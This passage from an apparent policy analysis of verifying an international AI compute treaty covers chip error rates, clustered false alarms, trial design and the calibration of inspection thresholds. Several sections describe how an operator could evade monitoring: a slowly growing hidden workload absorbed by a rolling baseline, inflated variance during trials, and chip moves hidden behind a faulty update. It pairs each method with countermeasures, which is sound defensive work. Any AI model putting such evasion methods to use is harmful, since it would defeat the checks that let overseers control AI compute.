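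Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective chips from ByteDance's clusters. Some chips repeated their error in every replay of the work that had exposed them, while others did so in as few as one in 100 million replays. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective chips. Engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug, but Zheng and colleagues could confirm the defective chip within an hour by replaying the exact job. Such a replay requires fully deterministic training, which changed the time per training step by no more than 0.01%. This is good evidence that an agreement could require determinism with little slowdown, at least within clusters of one chip type.

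Ordinary hardware failures are much more common. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in the same 54 days of Llama 3 training, nearly eight a day. A job that restarts from a saved copy repeats some of its work and may use more electricity than its operator declared. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Each repair could break a seal or leave a chip missing from the count.

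These rates also change between chip generations and over time. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the training-failure rate of Meta's new AMD chips more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed the causes. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), faulty computation was once the main cause of interruptions in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips but now accounts for only 7.4% of them. A false-alarm rate measured on one generation of chips in its first year could easily be wrong for the next generation, or for the same chips later.

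### Alarms that arrive together

A faulty software update can affect thousands of chips on the same day. The earlier check on the location of 20.2 million chips would raise about 20 false alarms a day. If the errors were independent, most days would have between 12 and 29. If all the false alarms instead came from faulty updates that occurred once every 500 days on average and affected 10,000 chips each, the average would still be 20 a day, but nearly half of all years would have none. Inspectors who can handle 20 alarms a day would then take 500 days to clear those from a single update.

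If false alarms come in groups of m, the variance of the total is m times as large as it would be if they were independent. In the example agreement, the expected number of false inquiries is 20 a year. If they were independent, there would be more than 40 in about one year in 40,000. If they came in groups of ten, there would be more than 40 in about one year in 19.

Groups of false alarms also undermine conclusions about particular countries. By the earlier calculation, a country with 100 sites would have eight or more false alarms in a year by chance only about once in 900 years, but a single bug in software that its operators shared could produce eight in a week.

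In a small real example from Lei and colleagues, a system issued 21 warnings about unusual numbers, besides the confirmed incidents. Eleven came from chips with faults that engineers could reproduce. Six came from one suspicious chip over a month, although no offline test could reproduce its fault. Three came from different chips while a model was warming up, when unusual values are normal. The paper doesn't explain the remaining one. Someone who treated the 21 warnings as independent would overestimate the number of separate problems.

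### Trials before the agreement takes effect

Joint trials would let the parties measure false-alarm rates before an alarm could damage anyone's reputation. A one-year trial at all 1,000 sites would include 52,000 checks. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be high enough to produce 30 false alarms over the next ten years, even if the trial produced none.

The trial would have to use sites that all the parties knew to be complying, such as jointly run test facilities. If a member cheated during the trial, inspectors would record the violation as ordinary noise and set the threshold too high. The trial should also include heat waves, software updates and the start of new training jobs. Inspectors could shorten the trial by deliberately causing faults, such as by installing a badly calibrated meter, and checking whether an inquiry finds the cause.

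No trial can reveal faults that develop later. In Zheng and colleagues' study, engineers detected only a quarter of the confirmed cases before the chips entered service, and 40% appeared around a year afterward. Inspectors will therefore have to recalibrate their checks while the agreement is in force.

### Who shapes the baseline

Recalibration lets operators influence their own thresholds. Lei and colleagues' system doubles its tolerance when a discrepancy exceeds it and lowers it again after a quiet period. This works well inside a company, where nobody is trying to deceive the system, but an operator under a treaty might try to.

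Suppose inspectors compare each week's electricity difference with the site's average over the previous 52 weeks, and leave the threshold at 336 MWh. An operator adds a hidden job that grows by 2 MWh every week. The average rises with it, so apart from random error, the latest reading is never more than about 53 MWh above the average. After three years, the hidden job uses 312 MWh a week, but the chance that it has raised an alarm is only about 29%. With a fixed baseline, an alarm would be almost certain.

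A party could also distort the original trial. If its sites ran unusually erratic workloads and the standard deviation was measured at 130 MWh instead of 100, the threshold for inquiries would be 437 MWh instead of 336. Once the sites returned to normal, the weekly chance of catching a 300 MWh job would be 8% instead of 36%.

Differences in the chips and software that honest operators use widen the baseline, the range of results that counts as normal. *DiFR* pooled results from different chips and software to set its baseline. For one of its three models, its standard test then missed the smallest deviations, such as a slight increase in the randomness setting. The test detected them again when the verifier used the same setup as the operator. One legitimate software package differed from the others by about as much as a deviation the test was meant to catch, so the researchers left it out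 of the main baseline. Under a treaty, that choice would decide whether every operator who used the package faced repeated false alarms.

It would be safer to calibrate on hardware that inspectors control, with a separate baseline for each approved combination of chip and software. Inspectors could update a baseline when an operator installed new equipment, but only after confirming the reason on site. They should also keep comparing readings with the original baseline. Requiring an inspection whenever the total shift exceeds 50 MWh would expose the growing job after about six months.

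### One cause, one event

The parties could also agree that alarms with the same established cause count as one event against the allowance and lead to one inquiry. The 10,000 location alarms from a faulty update would then use up only one false inquiry. The solution-monitoring researchers suggest something similar for sensor faults. The operator would resolve each fault and keep a record open to the IAEA, but would not have to report every case, so the agency would not be overloaded with information.

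This rule needs limits, because a government that knew about a faulty update, or caused one, could move chips on the same day and blame the update for the alarms. If 50 of the 10,000 chips had really moved, the IAEA's sampling formula shows that inspectors would have to locate 582 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one that had moved. They should also repeat the check on all 10,000 after the operator has fixed the update, because a chip that had really moved would still raise an alarm.
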